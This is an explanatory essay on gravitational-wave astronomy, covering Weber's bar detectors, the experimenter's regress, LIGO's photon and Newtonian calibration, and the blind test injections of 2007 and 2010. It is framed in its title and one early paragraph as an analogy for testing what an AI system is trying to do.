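# Blind signal injection and independent detectors in gravitational-wave astronomy, and what they suggest for detecting AI motivations

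## What does a gravitational-wave detector measure, and why was a detection hard to believe?

Gravitational waves are ripples in the geometry of space. Accelerating masses produce them, and they travel at the speed of light, stretching and squeezing whatever they pass through. Albert Einstein predicted them in 1916 from his general theory of relativity and understood that they would be very weak. Gravitational-wave astronomy is the effort to measure them on Earth and use them to study events that give off little or no light, such as the merger of two black holes. Physicists made the first direct detection in September 2015, after nearly fifty years of attempts.

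Nobody can check such a measurement by eye, so physicists test their equipment, including with fake signals that a few insiders add in secret, and check whether detectors far apart agree. Researchers who want to know what an AI system is trying to do have a similar problem. They cannot see its objective directly, and a test may find nothing only because it was badly designed.

As late as 1957, physicists did not agree that gravitational waves existed. *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020) quotes the physicist Peter Bergmann, who wrote after a conference that year that detecting them was not feasible and would not be "for a long time". Felix Pirani, whose theoretical work helped to establish that the waves were real, still thought in 1962 that nobody was likely ever to observe one directly. Indirect evidence came later, when astronomers found that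 a pair of orbiting stars, one of them a pulsar, was losing energy as the theory requires. This convinced most people that the waves existed, but it left open whether anyone could detect one in a laboratory.

### Strain and the interferometer

Physicists state the strength of a gravitational wave as its strain, h = ΔL/L, the fractional change it causes in a length L. *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000) gives the example of two black holes merging at the centre of our galaxy. When the waves reached Earth, their strain would be about 10⁻¹⁸, enough to change the distance from the Earth to the Sun by roughly the width of a germ. Mergers in other galaxies are much farther away, and a strong signal from one of them has a strain of about 10⁻²¹. That strain changes the length of a 4 km detector arm by 4×10⁻¹⁸ m, a few hundred times less than the width of a proton.

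The instrument that measures this is an interferometer. A laser beam meets a partly reflecting mirror, which sends half the light down each of two perpendicular arms. Mirrors at the far ends return it, and the two beams recombine. How bright the recombined light is depends on whether the crests of one beam meet the crests or the troughs of the other, and so on the difference between the two arm lengths. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, then does the reverse, and a light sensor at the output records the flicker. (The mirrors consist of atoms far larger than the motion in question. This does no harm, because the beam is centimetres wide and responds to the average position of an enormous number of them.)

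The rest of the engineering makes that flicker larger or reduces unwanted motion of the mirrors. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016), which announced the first detection, describes both. An extra mirror in each arm traps the light so it travels back and forth many times, which multiplies the effect of a wave by about 300. Recycling the light repeatedly raises 20 watts of laser power to 100 kilowatts inside each arm. Each 40 kg mirror hangs as the last stage of a four-stage pendulum, on a platform that actively counters ground motion. Together, the pendulum and platform reduce the shaking that reaches the mirror from the ground by a factor of more than ten billion at frequencies above 10 Hz.

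The detectors and runs that matter are few:

- LIGO: two US detectors with 4 km arms, at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana.
- Virgo, near Pisa in Italy, and KAGRA, in Japan. They now observe and publish with LIGO as one network.
- GEO 600: a smaller and less sensitive detector near Hanover in Germany.
- Initial LIGO's last two observing runs: S5 (2005–2007) and S6 (2009–2010).
- Advanced LIGO's runs: O1 (September 2015 to January 2016), O2 (2016–2017), O3 (2019–2020) and O4 (from 2023).

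The initial runs found no gravitational waves. The rebuilt Advanced LIGO started O1 between three and five times more sensitive than its predecessor in its best frequency band. The volume of space a detector can search grows as the cube of its sensitivity, so a threefold improvement puts 27 times as many galaxies within reach.

### Finding a signal in noise

A detector's output always contains noise. Above about 150 Hz, most of it comes from the laser light, which arrives as separate photons in slightly irregular numbers. At lower frequencies the noise has several causes, including the heat motion of the mirrors and their suspensions and any ground motion that gets past the detector's isolation. Physicists can characterise this steady noise well. Glitches, which are short bursts of noise from the instrument or its surroundings, are a worse problem because some of them resemble the signals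 that physicists are looking for.

For a merger, theory predicts the shape of the signal, and a matched filter makes use of that. It slides the predicted waveform along the data and measures at each moment how well the two agree. In the simplest case, where the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the measure is

$$\rho(t)=\frac{\sum_i d(t+t_i)\,h(t_i)}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i h(t_i)^2}}$$

where d is the data, h the predicted waveform and σ the typical size of the noise in one sample. If the data contain the waveform, every product in the top line tends to be positive and the sum grows. If they contain only noise, positive and negative products mostly cancel. The bottom line sets the scale, so that well-behaved noise typically gives a value of about 1 in either direction. Physicists call ρ the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. Suppose a signal is only half as large as the noise, but lasts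 for 1,600 samples. Its SNR is then about 0.5 × √1600 = 20, which is how a search can recover a wave that nobody could pick out of the raw trace. Real searches give more weight to the frequencies at which the detector is quiet, and they repeat the calculation for many waveforms, since nobody knows in advance what masses are merging.

But a high SNR in one detector is weak evidence. The formula assumes well-behaved noise, and a loud enough glitch can produce a high SNR even if it has the wrong shape. So a search first records triggers, the moments when the output for one detector exceeds a set threshold. It then keeps only coincidences, which are triggers in two or more detectors within the time a wave could take to travel between them (up to 10 milliseconds for the two LIGO sites). This helps because a local disturbance, such as a truck passing Hanford, doesn't move the mirrors at Livingston.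 Some coincidences still happen by chance, and how often they do (the false-alarm rate) must be calculated separately.

Coincidence is older than the interferometers. The man who introduced it to the field also gave the field its bad name.

### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber, a former naval radar officer at the University of Maryland, built his first detector in the early 1960s. It was a solid aluminium cylinder that hung from a steel wire in a vacuum tank, with crystals around its middle that turned vibration into voltage. A gravitational wave near the cylinder's natural frequency of about 1,660 Hz should set it vibrating. Bartusiak reports that the cylinder was five feet long because that was as much as Weber's student Robert Forward could get his arms around.

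With one bar, Weber could not distinguish a gravitational wave from the heat motion of the bar's own atoms, so he ran several and looked for simultaneous jumps. After a car hit one of his outbuildings and produced a huge pulse, he concluded that the detectors had to be much farther apart, and put one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 km from the other in Maryland. Over 81 days the pair produced 17 significant coincidences by Bartusiak's count, and some two dozen according to the American Physical Society's retrospective *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*. Weber also delayed the signal from one bar and found fewer coincidences, as expected if they were not all due to chance. He announced the result in Cincinnati in June 1969, to applause. A year later he claimed 311 coincidences in seven months, apparently concentrated in the direction of the centre of the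 galaxy.

The rate was about 1,000 times what general relativity led physicists to expect, according to the philosopher of science Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) puts the strain implied by Weber's events at around 10⁻¹⁶, which is 100,000 times the peak strain that LIGO eventually measured. The timing of the events also didn't fit a source at the galactic centre. They peaked once every 24 hours, but the Earth is transparent to gravitational waves, so such a source should have produced a peak every 12 hours. The daily pattern later disappeared.

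Still, people took Weber seriously enough to build their own detectors. *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (Physics Today, October 1973) reported the first American results. Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had seen nothing in 18 days of data, and Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs had seen nothing in three months. Tyson's bar responded at 710 Hz and Weber's at 1,660 Hz, so a defender of Weber could say that Tyson was searching at the wrong frequency. That objection didn't apply to the Munich group, which made its experiment as similar to Weber's as it could and also found nothing. Groups in Glasgow, Moscow and Tokyo found nothing either.

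Meanwhile, Weber's analysis was losing credibility for several reasons, which Franklin lists. Weber admitted to a programming error that had generated false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors' data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Critics suspected him of adjusting his threshold until the excess looked best, and Garwin and Levine showed in a computer simulation that this could produce a signal where none existed. Weber denied doing this, and in 1976 he published results at a range of thresholds, with an excess that ran from 2.1 standard deviations to more than 4.

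The dispute most relevant to what follows was over calibration. Weber's critics put acoustic pulses of known energy into their own bars, and their analysis found them. Franklin reports that Weber's procedure failed to find such pulses, both when Weber used it and when his critics did. The critics used a linear method to process the data, while Weber used a nonlinear one based on the square of the signal. Weber conceded that the linear method was better for short pulses, which is what most physicists expected gravitational waves to be. He then reasoned that real waves must be longer. He also acknowledged long stretches of data in which his method gave an excess above 4 standard deviations and the linear method gave essentially nothing.

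This might have looked to Weber like a discovery about the waves, but everyone else saw a fault in his method. His critics tested the idea by running the nonlinear method on their own data and by searching for long pulses, and found nothing either way. In a 1977 letter to *Nature*, Weber wrote that test signals inserted into his data stream from time to time would be found. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' account, and nobody seems to have followed it up. According to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), almost everyone in the field had already agreed by 1975 that Weber had not detected gravitational waves. Levine, in *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments, 1960-1975* (2004), blamed Weber's "extremely hands-on" way of analysing data.

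### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972, used the episode to describe a general problem he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to know whether there are detectable waves, but the only sure sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result, and the right result depends on the disputed question of whether there are waves to find. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he maintains that the null results alone did not discredit Weber's claims. It also took a determined effort by certain scientists to get agreement on whose experiments counted as competent.

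Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that calibration can break the circle. If a detector recovers a pulse of known energy, then it works, whatever the truth about gravitational waves. The critics' detectors passed this test, and the critics had also exchanged data and programs and tried Weber's own method, so Franklin thinks the community reached a reasoned judgment.

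Collins replies that calibration assumes the artificial pulse acts on the detector as a gravitational wave would, and that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this assumption. At least one physicist did object that an electrical push at one end of a bar is not the same as a wave acting on all of it. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Franklin grants that the case is unusual, since in most experiments nobody has reason to question the test signal.

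Franklin's account of the Weber case seems to me stronger than Collins's, and that judgment doesn't rest only on calibration. Finding coincidences between data taken four hours apart counts against an analysis, whatever one thinks of test pulses. But Collins's objection doesn't depend on Weber. A planted signal shows that a detector can find signals like the planted one, and somebody still has to argue that a real signal would be like that.

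Between Weber's work and 2015, by Collins's count, physicists using more sensitive detectors claimed about half a dozen more detections and failed to convince other scientists of any of them. So when an alert arrived in September 2015, Collins and most of the scientists at first took it for another false alarm.

### GW150914

The signal, named GW150914 after its date, reached Earth on September 14, 2015, at 09:50:45 UTC. It arrived at Livingston first and at Hanford 6.9 milliseconds later, within the 10 milliseconds allowed for a coincident detection. An automatic search for bursts of any shape reported it within three minutes. Matched filtering later gave it a combined SNR of 24, and its peak strain was 1.0×10⁻²¹. *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016), by the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, points out that the signal was strong enough to see in the data without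 any predicted waveform, once physicists had filtered out the frequencies where the detectors are noisiest.

Over about 0.2 seconds the wave went through about eight cycles while its frequency rose from 35 to 150 Hz, where it was strongest. Two orbiting bodies give off gravitational waves at twice the frequency of their orbit, so at the peak the two bodies were circling each other 75 times a second. The rate at which the frequency rose shows that their combined mass was about 70 times that of the Sun. Bodies that heavy orbiting that fast would be only about 350 km apart, and black holes are the only known objects that could fit. The full analysis by Abbott and colleagues put their masses at 36 and 29 solar masses and the mass of the black hole they formed at 62, with the other three solar masses radiated as gravitational waves. It put their distance at roughly 1.3 billion light-years. Virgo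 was out of service for an upgrade and GEO 600 was not sensitive enough to register the event, so the evidence came from the two LIGO detectors alone.

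## How do physicists check that a detector responds correctly to a known push?

Agreement between two detectors is good evidence only if each measures the motion of its mirrors correctly. To check this, LIGO's physicists disturb the detector by a known amount and see whether that amount appears in the data, much as Weber's critics did with their bars. They have to move a 40 kg mirror by less than the width of a proton without touching it, so they push it with light.

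### The photon calibrator

A photon calibrator is an auxiliary laser aimed at the mirror at the end of an arm. Light carries momentum, so a beam of power P that reflects straight back off the mirror pushes it with a force of 2P/c, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the light reversing direction. If the beam arrives at an angle θ, the force along the arm is 2P cos θ/c. A constant push would only hold the mirror slightly to one side, so physicists vary the laser's power at a chosen frequency, which moves the mirror back and forth at that frequency.

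How far it moves follows from Newton's second law. The mirror hangs as a pendulum, but at frequencies well above its natural swing it moves almost as if it were floating free. The size of the motion is then

$$x\approx\frac{2P\cos\theta}{c\,M\,\omega^{2}}$$

where P is now the size of the variation in power, M is the mirror's mass and ω is 2π times the frequency. Take a variation of 1 watt at 100 Hz, a 40 kg mirror and a beam that arrives almost head-on. The force is 6.7×10⁻⁹ newtons, less than the weight of a microgram. With ω at about 628 per second, the mirror moves about 4×10⁻¹⁶ m, a quarter of the width of a proton. Over a 4 km arm that is a strain of 10⁻¹⁹, a hundred times the peak of GW150914. Because ω is squared, the same laser at 1,000 Hz moves the mirror a hundred times less.

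The measured motion also depends on where the light hits the mirror. A single beam at the centre would slightly deform the surface where the main laser reflects, so LIGO uses two beams of equal power on opposite sides of the centre. If they are unbalanced or badly placed, the mirror twists as well as moves. *Toward Low-Latency, High-Fidelity Calibration of the LIGO Detectors with Enhanced Monitoring Tools* (Wade, Betzwieser and colleagues, 2025) identifies this twisting as the largest remaining uncertainty in the push. The problem is worse at Hanford, where physicists keep the main beam more than 20 mm off centre to avoid small defects in the mirror coating that absorb light. The estimated uncertainty in the mirror's motion is 0.3% at Hanford and 0.15% at Livingston, which has better coatings, compared with 0.72% in O1.

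Most of the other quantities in the formula are easy to measure accurately. LIGO's physicists weigh the mirrors to within 10 grams, and *Photon Calibration Performance of KAGRA during the 4th Joint Observing Run (O4)* (2025) lists the angle as a minor source of error, since cos θ is so close to 1. The laser power is harder to measure. National standards laboratories in the United States and Germany measure the response of portable light sensors. These are then sent to the observatories, where physicists use them to calibrate the sensors that stay there. *Improved accuracy of the reference photon calibration standards* (Bhattacharjee, Grimaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two laboratories' measurements agreed to about 0.2% over nearly three years. The comparisons at the observatories stayed within similar limits, but they varied much more than expected from their estimated errors,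 and nobody yet knows why.

### From the light sensor to the strain

Even when physicists know the push exactly, the correct output isn't obvious, because LIGO's mirrors never move freely. The interferometer works only while the mirrors stay extremely close to their set positions, so a control system senses any change in the difference between the arms' lengths and pushes a mirror to cancel it. *A Tale of Two Calibrators* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that this suppresses motion at frequencies up to about 300 Hz, which covers most of a signal like GW150914. The light sensor detects only the motion that remains, and physicists have to calculate how far the arms would have moved without the control system.

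Wade and colleagues give the relation at each frequency f as

$$h(f)=\frac{R(f)}{L}\,d_{\rm err}(f),\qquad R(f)=\frac{1+G(f)}{C(f)}$$

where d_err is the leftover signal, L the arm length and R the detector's response function. C is the signal that the sensor produces for each metre of difference between the arms. G, the gain, measures how strongly the control system pushes back. Suppose G is 9 at some frequency, so that the sensor registers only a tenth of the motion. If the physicists' model has G at 10, they multiply by 11 instead of 10, and the strain they report is 10% too large. (Both C and G also shift the timing of an oscillation, so a wrong model can distort a signal's phase as well as its size.)

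So any error in the model becomes an error in the reported wave. The true response drifts as the mirrors warm up, their alignment shifts and stray electric charge builds up near them. Physicists can measure R in full only during breaks in observing, so the rest of the time they rely on the model, corrected for the drifts they can track.

Calibration errors affect detection less than they affect estimates of what produced the wave. Wade and colleagues point out that a search loses sensitivity only with the square of the calibration error, so a 10% error reduces sensitivity by roughly 1%. Errors below 10% in size and 10 degrees in phase have not limited detection. But errors in estimates of the source grow in direct proportion to the calibration error. Strain falls off with distance, so if the reported strain is 10% too small throughout, the source seems about 10% too far away.

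### Hardware injections

A push at one frequency leaves most of the steps between the mirror's motion and the published result untested. In a fuller test, called a hardware injection, physicists move a mirror so that the detector responds as it would to a gravitational wave. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how LIGO did this during its first observing run (O1).

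Physicists start with a predicted strain, such as that of two merging black holes. Digital filters convert it into a voltage for the calibrator's laser, boosting the high frequencies because the mirror responds less to them. A fast circuit makes the laser's power follow the voltage. Pushing one mirror is enough because a separate control loop keeps the average length of the arms constant, so when the calibrator lengthens one arm, the loop shortens the other. A sensor measures the light reflected from the mirror to record the push it received. The physicists can then compare the recovered signal with both the one they intended to send and the one they delivered.

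At the start of O1, physicists moved the mirrors with electrodes that were also part of the control system. In December 2015 they switched to the photon calibrators, which could make larger movements. But with about 1 watt of power available, the calibrators could not reproduce the last, high-frequency part of the signal from a merger of two neutron stars 330 million light-years away.

After the GW150914 detection, the team injected ten similar waveforms into both detectors between October 2 and 6, 2015. In January 2016 it injected ten more that resembled GW151226, a weaker merger signal from the previous month. A matched-filter search found 19 of the 20. It missed one whose expected SNR at Livingston was 6, because noise took the measured value below the search's threshold of 5.5. (Biwer and colleagues place the miss in the GW150914 set. But they also count ten out of ten for that set and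 nine for the other, so it probably belonged to the GW151226 set.)

One injection was recovered with SNRs of 16.1 at Hanford and 10.9 at Livingston, much weaker than the expected 22.1 and 13.4. The team attributes this to a loud glitch at Livingston just afterwards, but doesn't explain why the Hanford value fell too. A search for bursts of any shape found 28 of the 34 injections that resembled GW150914.

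The team also simulated the faint background that many distant mergers should produce together, but made it strong enough to find in ten minutes of data. The injected strength was 8.7×10⁻⁵, as a fraction of the energy density that would make the universe spatially flat, and the search measured 8.8×10⁻⁵ with an uncertainty of 0.6×10⁻⁵. Throughout the run, the team injected 15 steady tones to imitate spinning neutron stars. It recovered 14 of them and lost the lowest, at 12 Hz, in the detectors' noise.

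Physicists used the tones to check sign and timing. If the calibration had the wrong sign at one site, a stretch there would look like a squeeze, and the data would appear to conflict with data from the other site. The signs were correct, but the recovered phases lagged by an amount proportional to frequency, which is what a fixed delay produces. The delay was about 150 microseconds and arose in the injection equipment, so it did not affect real signals. Another fault in that equipment sometimes cut off the tones at Hanford at apparently random times, and nobody found the cause. A mismatch between an injected signal and its recovered version can therefore come from the injection equipment as well as from the detector.

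Hardware injections take up observing time and disturb the detector, so LIGO can make only a limited number. Analysts can make many more software injections, in which they add a simulated waveform to the recorded data and run the search again. By repeating this for thousands of combinations of mass, distance and direction, they can estimate what share of real signals a search would miss. But the simulated waveform bypasses the mirror, the light sensor and the response model, so software injections can't reveal a wrong response model, a flipped sign or a timing error in the detector. Hardware injections can reveal these errors, and they also test the search software.

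Biwer and colleagues used the hardware injections to check that the software ones were realistic. For each waveform, they made 50 software injections near the time of the hardware injection and compared the SNRs, which mostly agreed. They also used some very loud hardware injections to learn which other sensors at the site respond to a moving mirror. Physicists use this information when deciding what data to discard.

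### How accurate is the reported strain?

For GW150914, physicists worked for months to get the calibration error below 10% in amplitude and 10 degrees in phase. Wade and colleagues report that LIGO now produces strain data of the same quality about three seconds after the detector records it.

Physicists now check a detector's calibration while it is observing. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2025) describes photon calibrators that pushed mirrors continuously at eight frequencies during the first part of O4. Software compares each known push with the strain that the detector reports at that frequency, and the ratio is 1 if the detector is perfectly calibrated. The results feed into hourly estimates of the calibration error between 10 and 5,000 Hz. Software also subtracts the signals produced by these pushes from the data before anyone searches it.

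This monitoring showed LIGO's physicists how inaccurate the response model is while a detector warms up. For the first 1.5 to 2 hours after the main laser reaches full power, the mirrors absorb heat and change shape, and the model doesn't fully account for this. Early in O4, LIGO added pushes at very low frequencies to track the change, but stopped when it suspected the pushes were adding noise at higher frequencies.

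The strain is therefore less certain than the push used to check it. *GW240925 and GW250207* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 the uncertainty was at most about 2% in amplitude and 2 degrees in phase at Livingston, and 2.5% and 6 degrees at Virgo. *Updated Upper Limits on the Isotropic Gravitational-Wave Background* (2026) combines the largest amplitude uncertainties of the separate detectors and gets 6.2% for the second part of O4 and 13.4% for the stretch that followed, when Hanford's uncertainty was unusually large. The larger figure made little difference to the search for the background.

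### Checks that don't depend on the laser

An error in the power sensors can escape both the monitoring and the hardware injections. Suppose the sensors read 1% high. Physicists would believe they were pushing the mirrors 1% harder than they were, and would calibrate the detector to match. An injection made with the same kind of sensor would also be 1% too weak, so the detector would record it at exactly the intended strength. To find such an error, physicists need a push that doesn't rely on measuring light.

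A Newtonian calibrator pulls on a detector's mirror with a known gravitational force. It is a rotor with unevenly distributed mass that spins near the mirror, and physicists calculate the force from the rotor's shape and distance. Jones and colleagues analysed a direct comparison between a Newtonian calibrator and a photon calibrator, made at Hanford in September 2020. The rotor pulled on the mirror of one arm with a force of about 19 trillionths of a newton while the photon calibrator pushed the mirror of the other arm, at frequencies a tenth of a hertz apart. The experimenters then swapped the frequencies, in case the detector responded differently at the two.

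For each push, they divided the measured strain by the expected strain. The photon calibrator's ratios were consistently 0.5% to 1% higher than the rotor's. The gap is mostly within the measurement errors. They have not found its cause, but mainly suspect an unrecognised error in one of the two systems. A 1% gap does not threaten any detection, because searches tolerate errors of that size, but it will matter for the more sensitive detectors now being planned. *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026) reports an uncertainty of 0.17% for Virgo's Newtonian calibrator, a third of its photon calibrator's. Virgo has already made the Newtonian calibrator its reference, and used it to recalibrate the photon calibrator just before O4.

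Gravitational waves that are loud enough offer another check. General relativity predicts how the frequency and strength of a merger signal change together, and every detector in the network receives the same wave. If the signal looks distorted at certain frequencies at only one site, that site's calibration is probably wrong. Abac and colleagues tried this on GW240925, which arrived on September 25, 2024, when a setting in Hanford's control system didn't match the value in its response model. The resulting error reached about 20% in size and 12 degrees in phase. The team analysed the signal while allowing Hanford's calibration to vary widely, and the error they inferred agreed with the one measured by instruments at the site, although it was less precise. The comparison also revealed that two parts of the analysis had been following different conventions for calibration errors, an old mistake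 that had made little difference before O4.

The team put the method to practical use with GW250207, a signal detected on February 7, 2025, that was more than twice as loud as GW240925. Hanford had only just reached its low-noise state and was still settling, so the team had no reliable measurement of its response and calibrated its data from the signal itself. Recovering a third detector's data helps locate the source. For GW240925, adding the corrected Hanford data shrank the volume of space in which the source could lie by a factor of about 50.

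### What a known push leaves out

All of these methods test a detector's response to signals that someone has thought of. Collins's objection from the Weber dispute also applies here, since a force on one mirror is not a gravitational wave. Biwer and colleagues accept that the detector responds differently to the two, but reply that physicists understand the difference well and that it matters only at high frequencies. That seems to me a good answer, but it comes from the theory of how gravitational waves act on an interferometer, which pushing a mirror cannot test.

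The choice of waveforms is a more practical limit. The O1 team injected simulated signals from mergers, spinning neutron stars and a gravitational-wave background, all with shapes taken from existing theory. They used simulated black hole mergers even to test the search for bursts of any shape. Recovering these signals well is weak evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar kind of source.

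Calibrating from real signals doesn't remove this limit either, because Abac and colleagues assume that general relativity describes the wave correctly. They note that a calibration error can look like a departure from the theory or hide one. If physicists have used a signal to correct a detector, that detector's data from the same signal provide a weaker test of general relativity.

The O1 injections also left the analysts' judgment largely untested, because LIGO did not try to keep them secret. It had sometimes kept injections secret in earlier runs.

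## What did the secret test signals of 2007 and 2010 show?

In its last two observing runs, initial LIGO used blind injections to test its analysts as well as its detectors. A few insiders secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, and everyone else had to decide whether the signal was real. Published accounts describe three of these injections in detail, two from 2007 and one from 2010. The analysts voted to announce one as a discovery and spent 18 months on another without deciding whether it was real. Their main search discarded the third because of an earthquake.

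### The rules

Most hardware injections were not secret. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) describes thousands of them in LIGO's data, which physicists scheduled and catalogued so that searches could exclude them. But nobody marked the time of a blind injection. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), a small team in 2007 could make a few blind injections or none, and would not tell the analysts whether it had made any until the search was over.

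The injectors could choose to inject nothing, so any candidate might be real and the analysts had to investigate it. If they had known that a fake was coming, they could have assumed the first good candidate was the fake without investigating.

The collaborations agreed on similar terms for the 2009–2010 run. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, the LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein recall that the injection team was about five people with the technical skill to carry out an injection, and that even much of the top management did not know what they had done. The details were to stay in an envelope until the searches were complete. The injection equipment left traces in certain data channels, and everyone else was on their honour not to look at them. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012), the aim was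 to test both the search software and the procedures for validating a candidate.

### The Equinox Event

On September 21, 2007, the injectors added a pulse that lasted about 12 milliseconds and was strongest near 58 Hz. It didn't imitate any particular astronomical source, so it tested the search for bursts of any shape, which looks for moments when several detectors record unusual power together.

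Analysts searched 266 days of data with three programs. They had set the thresholds in advance so that noise alone would rarely exceed them, and one event did. The program that found it looks for a single gravitational wave that fits the data from all the detectors at once. A second program ranked the event among the ordinary noise. The third searched only above 300 Hz and could not have detected it.

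The successful program put the event's frequency at 110 Hz. This is compatible with a pulse that was strongest at 58 Hz, because such a short pulse covers a wide range of frequencies and the search was about twice as sensitive at 100 Hz as at 70 Hz. The pulse was also faint. In tests with software injections at 100 Hz, the search found only about half of those as strong as this one.

The analysts could find nothing wrong with the instruments. But the noise around 110 Hz was unsteady in all the detectors, and Virgo and GEO 600 were too insensitive there to be of much help. By comparing the event with accidental coincidences, the analysts estimated that noise would produce something similar once in 43 years. They had, however, given noise several chances, since they had run different programs on different combinations of detectors and frequency bands. Together these searches amounted to 5.1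 years of data. The chance of at least one such accident was therefore

$$1-e^{-5.1/43}\approx 11\%$$

They considered this too high to rule out an accident, so they neither confirmed the event nor dismissed it. Collins followed the whole investigation and wrote his book *Gravity's Ghost* about it. Physics World's review of the book, *The ghost in the machine*, describes hundreds of teleconferences and thousands of emails over 18 months, up to a meeting in March 2009 at which the injectors revealed the truth. The program turned out to have recovered the shape of the pulse well.

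This should not count as a failure to detect the signal. With an 11% chance of an accident, a claim of discovery would have been correct only by luck, and researchers who remembered Weber had reason to be careful. The 18-month delay is harder to defend. According to Nautilus, it was unclear before 2011 whether any level of evidence would have led the collaboration to agree on a detection. If so, the delay came partly from the lack of a standard, which more analysis of the same data could not have provided.

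### A signal lost to an earthquake

The other injection of 2007 imitated an inspiral, in which two bodies orbit closer and closer until they merge. Their masses were 1.1 and 5.1 times that of the Sun, which would make them a neutron star and a black hole. The signal was strong enough for matched filtering to find it in all three LIGO detectors. (Initial LIGO had a second, smaller detector at Hanford.)

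But earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston at the time. The search had a rule, called a veto, that removed such periods from the data, so the signal did not appear in the main list of candidates.

The analysts had planned for this possibility. After completing the main list, they were to search the vetoed data for anything exceptionally loud. Before this search began, the injectors revealed what they had done. The analysts then found the signal, but they already knew it was there, so this part of the procedure never had a blind test.

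The analysts still investigated the candidate as they would a real one. It was louder than every accidental coincidence in their background sample, so noise would produce one as loud less than once in 14 years. The best-fitting waveforms corresponded to objects of 1.0 to 1.1 and 5.6 to 5.9 solar masses, close to the true values. The earthquakes had increased the number of accidental coincidences, but these involved only two detectors at a time, and the data around them looked nothing like the data around the candidate. The analysts concluded they would probably have pursued the candidate and ruled out the earthquakes as its cause.

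That may be right, but they reached this conclusion when they already knew the answer. The exercise does show that a veto can remove a signal that the rest of the search is able to find. Analysts need to estimate how often that happens, and to re-examine the discarded data without relying on being told what is in it.

### The Big Dog

In September 2010, Kanner was a graduate student who had helped build LIGO and Virgo's first rapid alert system. The system sent him a text message at about 2:40 a.m. on the 16th. The plots showed a loud signal that rose in frequency, the "chirp" that physicists expect from two merging bodies. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour and decided to alert astronomers.

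The alert went to several robotic telescopes and to Swift, a satellite that observes X-rays. They looked for an afterglow, which a merger might produce if one of the bodies was a neutron star. The estimated direction was in the constellation Canis Major, so the event became known as the Big Dog. According to Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!*, the source might lie anywhere in a region of more than 160 square degrees, about 800 times the area of the full Moon. The telescopes could photograph only a small part of this region, and a preliminary analysis of the images found no afterglow.

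*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 at Hanford and 10 at Livingston. Virgo was about a quarter as sensitive as LIGO and, as expected, recorded nothing above the search's threshold. A more careful analysis later found a weak signal in Virgo's data that agreed with the other two. The analysts eventually estimated that noise would produce such a candidate once in 7,000 years, compared with once in 43 years for the Equinox Event.

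A very loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds before the merger might have cast doubt on the signal. Glitches of this type occurred there 10 to 30 times a day. But the signal spent less than four seconds in the detector's frequency range, so it did not overlap with the glitch. The signal was also still there when the analysts removed the glitch from the data and repeated the analysis.

They worked on the event for six months and wrote a paper for publication. Some 700 scientists had to agree on the text, and they argued over whether to call the event a detection, a discovery or only evidence. The title they chose claimed only "evidence" that the detectors had directly recorded waves from two merging black holes.

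The final stage took place in Arcadia, California, on March 14, 2011, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 on video. A detection committee that had not done the analysis had reviewed the work. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, a unanimous vote found the evidence good enough to announce. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened the envelope he had carried for more than six months and told the scientists that the signal was fake.

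### What the analysts inferred, and what the injectors had sent

The analysts had found the signal at the right time but had mistaken its source for two black holes. The injectors had simulated a neutron star and a black hole, and had placed them far from Canis Major.

Part of the difficulty is that a chirp does not reveal the two masses separately. How quickly the frequency rises depends mostly on one combination of the two, which physicists call the chirp mass:

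$$\mathcal{M}=\left(\frac{m_1^{3}\,m_2^{3}}{m_1+m_2}\right)^{1/5}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies. Fairhurst gives the analysts' estimate as 4.4 to 5.2 solar masses, with one body between one and four times as heavy as the other. Take a chirp mass of 4.7. Two bodies of 5.4 solar masses each would produce it, and these would have to be black holes. So would bodies of 11.3 and 2.8 solar masses, and the lighter of those might just be a neutron star, since neutron stars are thought to have less than about 3 solar masses. The distance was uncertain for a similar reason. A distant binary that we see face-on can look much like a nearer one that we see from the side, and the estimate ran from 60 to 180 million light-years.

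This ambiguity was only part of the explanation. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration reports that within hours of the opening, its members found two mistakes in the injection software. The software used an outdated waveform model, so when analysts compared the signal with newer waveforms, the closest match had the wrong masses. It also had a sign error at one detector, which moved the mirrors there in the opposite direction from the one intended. Analysts locate a wave's source partly by comparing the stretching and squeezing at different sites, so the reversed signal pointed them to the wrong part of the sky. Once they allowed for both mistakes, they recovered the right values.

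Abadie and colleagues give a more favourable account. They say the analysts' ranges, combined over several waveform models, agreed with most of the injected values, including the chirp mass and sky position. They do not mention the software errors. They had probably already allowed for the sign error, since it is hard to see how a source far from Canis Major would otherwise count as a match. They also say the analysts recognised that at least one of the bodies was spinning fast, on an axis tilted from that of the orbit.

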